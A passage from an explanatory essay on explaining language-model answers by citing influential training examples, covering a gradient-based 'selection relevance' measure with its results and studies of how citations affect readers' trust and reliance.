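Even a tool that searched every stage and scored every text correctly would have to choose a few texts to show. In the toy model, a list of the three most influential cases would contain both "acceptable" cases and only one of the five "wrong" ones, so the reader would think that most precedents went against the verdict. If the tool listed only supporting cases, the reader would think that all the precedents supported the verdict.

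In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) discuss two more faults of real rankings. The top examples often repeat one another, as the diary, the letters and the email do. They also tend to be outliers that rank near the top for many unrelated answers. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) had found this second problem in influence functions in *RelatIF*. Schoenegger and Roth therefore score the selected examples together, as a set.

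Their measure, selection relevance, uses gradients, which show how training on a text would change the model's weights. It asks how closely a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients can reproduce the gradient of the answer. If $G$ is the answer's gradient and $\hat{G}$ is the reconstruction, averaged over many answers, the score in decibels is

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G - \hat{G}\rVert^2}$$

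A score of 0 means the examples do no better than a reconstruction of zero, which uses no examples. Suppose the answer's gradient is $(1, 1)$, where the first number stands for consent and the second for privacy. Two examples that are both $(1, 0)$ can reproduce only the consent part and score 3 decibels. Replacing one of them with $(0, 1)$ raises the score to 6. Two outliers at $(10, 0)$ score $-16$, because the weights must add up to 1 and their weighted sum is therefore still $(10, 0)$.

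The researchers fine-tuned three small models on a public set of conversations and selected ten examples to explain each of 1,000 texts. They ranked the examples with two gradient-based methods and with a simple measure of word overlap. They also tried a selection rule that chooses from the top 100 and gives credit for representing the others:

$$F(S) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i, j)$$

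Each of the 100 examples $i$ contributes credit based on its similarity to the closest example in the chosen set $S$, so adding a second near-copy to $S$ adds almost no credit. The table shows the version that weights this credit and rank equally.

| Ten examples chosen | Two gradient-based methods | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 and −22.3 | +22.2 |
| Balanced for coverage | −20.3 and −20.2 | +30.0 |
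| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 | −1.0 |

With the gradient-based methods, the ten most influential examples did far worse than ten random ones, and balancing for coverage helped only a little. The least influential examples did best, but they scored just below 0, as a set of examples with almost no gradient would, so readers probably learned very little from them. Schoenegger and Roth argue that such examples at least do not move the model away from its answer, though they also say that the scores are not high in absolute terms.

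To check the measure, they trained each model for one more step on the chosen examples and compared the result with that of a step on random examples. Among selections that scored above 0, higher scores were associated with larger rises in the probability of the original answer (a correlation of 0.58). Over the full range of scores, there was almost no correlation.

The success of word overlap would be a poor reason to use it to choose citations. It shows that similar texts would push the model towards its answer if it trained on them now, but Schoenegger and Roth say they cannot rule out that these texts had little or no influence during the original training. They regard relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They also did not test whether people found any of the selections useful.

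### How readers respond

Judging how a citation affects readers requires separating trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what they do with the advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws this distinction and summarises earlier controlled studies. Explanations can make people rely on an AI more without improving their decisions. Access to sources may help people notice wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

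Some experiments have tested how people respond when they are shown training examples. In 2019 Jianlong Zhou and colleagues showed people a model's predictions alongside training examples that had influenced them to varying degrees. The influential examples increased trust, but only when the model performed well. Also in 2019, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues asked about 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Workers tended to find the program less fair when the explanation described what had happened to matching defendants in the training data than when it used other styles. Reuben Binns and colleagues had found in 2018 that the style of an explanation affected people's perceptions of justice mainly when they could compare several styles.

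These results suggest that people can find training cases reassuring about a prediction and still consider them a poor basis for judging a person. The two fairness experiments come closest to testing contested judgments, but they measured what people thought of a program's decision about someone else, not whether cases persuaded them that an act was right or wrong.

More detailed evidence can lower trust without changing behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with evidence from the sources. The 26 participants, who also used an ordinary interface, trusted the model less when they saw the evidence ($p = 0.015$, a medium-sized effect). The study found no significant difference in how much they relied on the model's answers or in how confident they were, though with so few participants it could have missed a modest change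 in reliance. Still, developers shouldn't assume that users who trust a model less will also rely on it less.

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance on factual answers by counting how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The verdict about the phone has no agreed right answer, but a study could ask readers to predict the assistant's next verdict, for example about the work rota on the fridge. If the diary, the letters and the email made readers more confident but their predictions no more accurate, the citation would have misled them about the assistant. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) has a suitable design, which randomly assigns people to one of five conditions, including an answer alone, an answer with an argument for it, and an answer with arguments on both sides. The last would correspond to also showing the user the strongest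 case for reading the messages.

Many readers might also ignore the cases. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers, one of them objectively better, and asked which they trusted. Naming sources increased trust more than anything else they tested, but only for factual and technical questions. On subjective questions, participants mostly disregarded the sources, and some dismissed explanations on subjects they felt they already understood. A user who believes that couples should have no secrets might never open the diary conversation.
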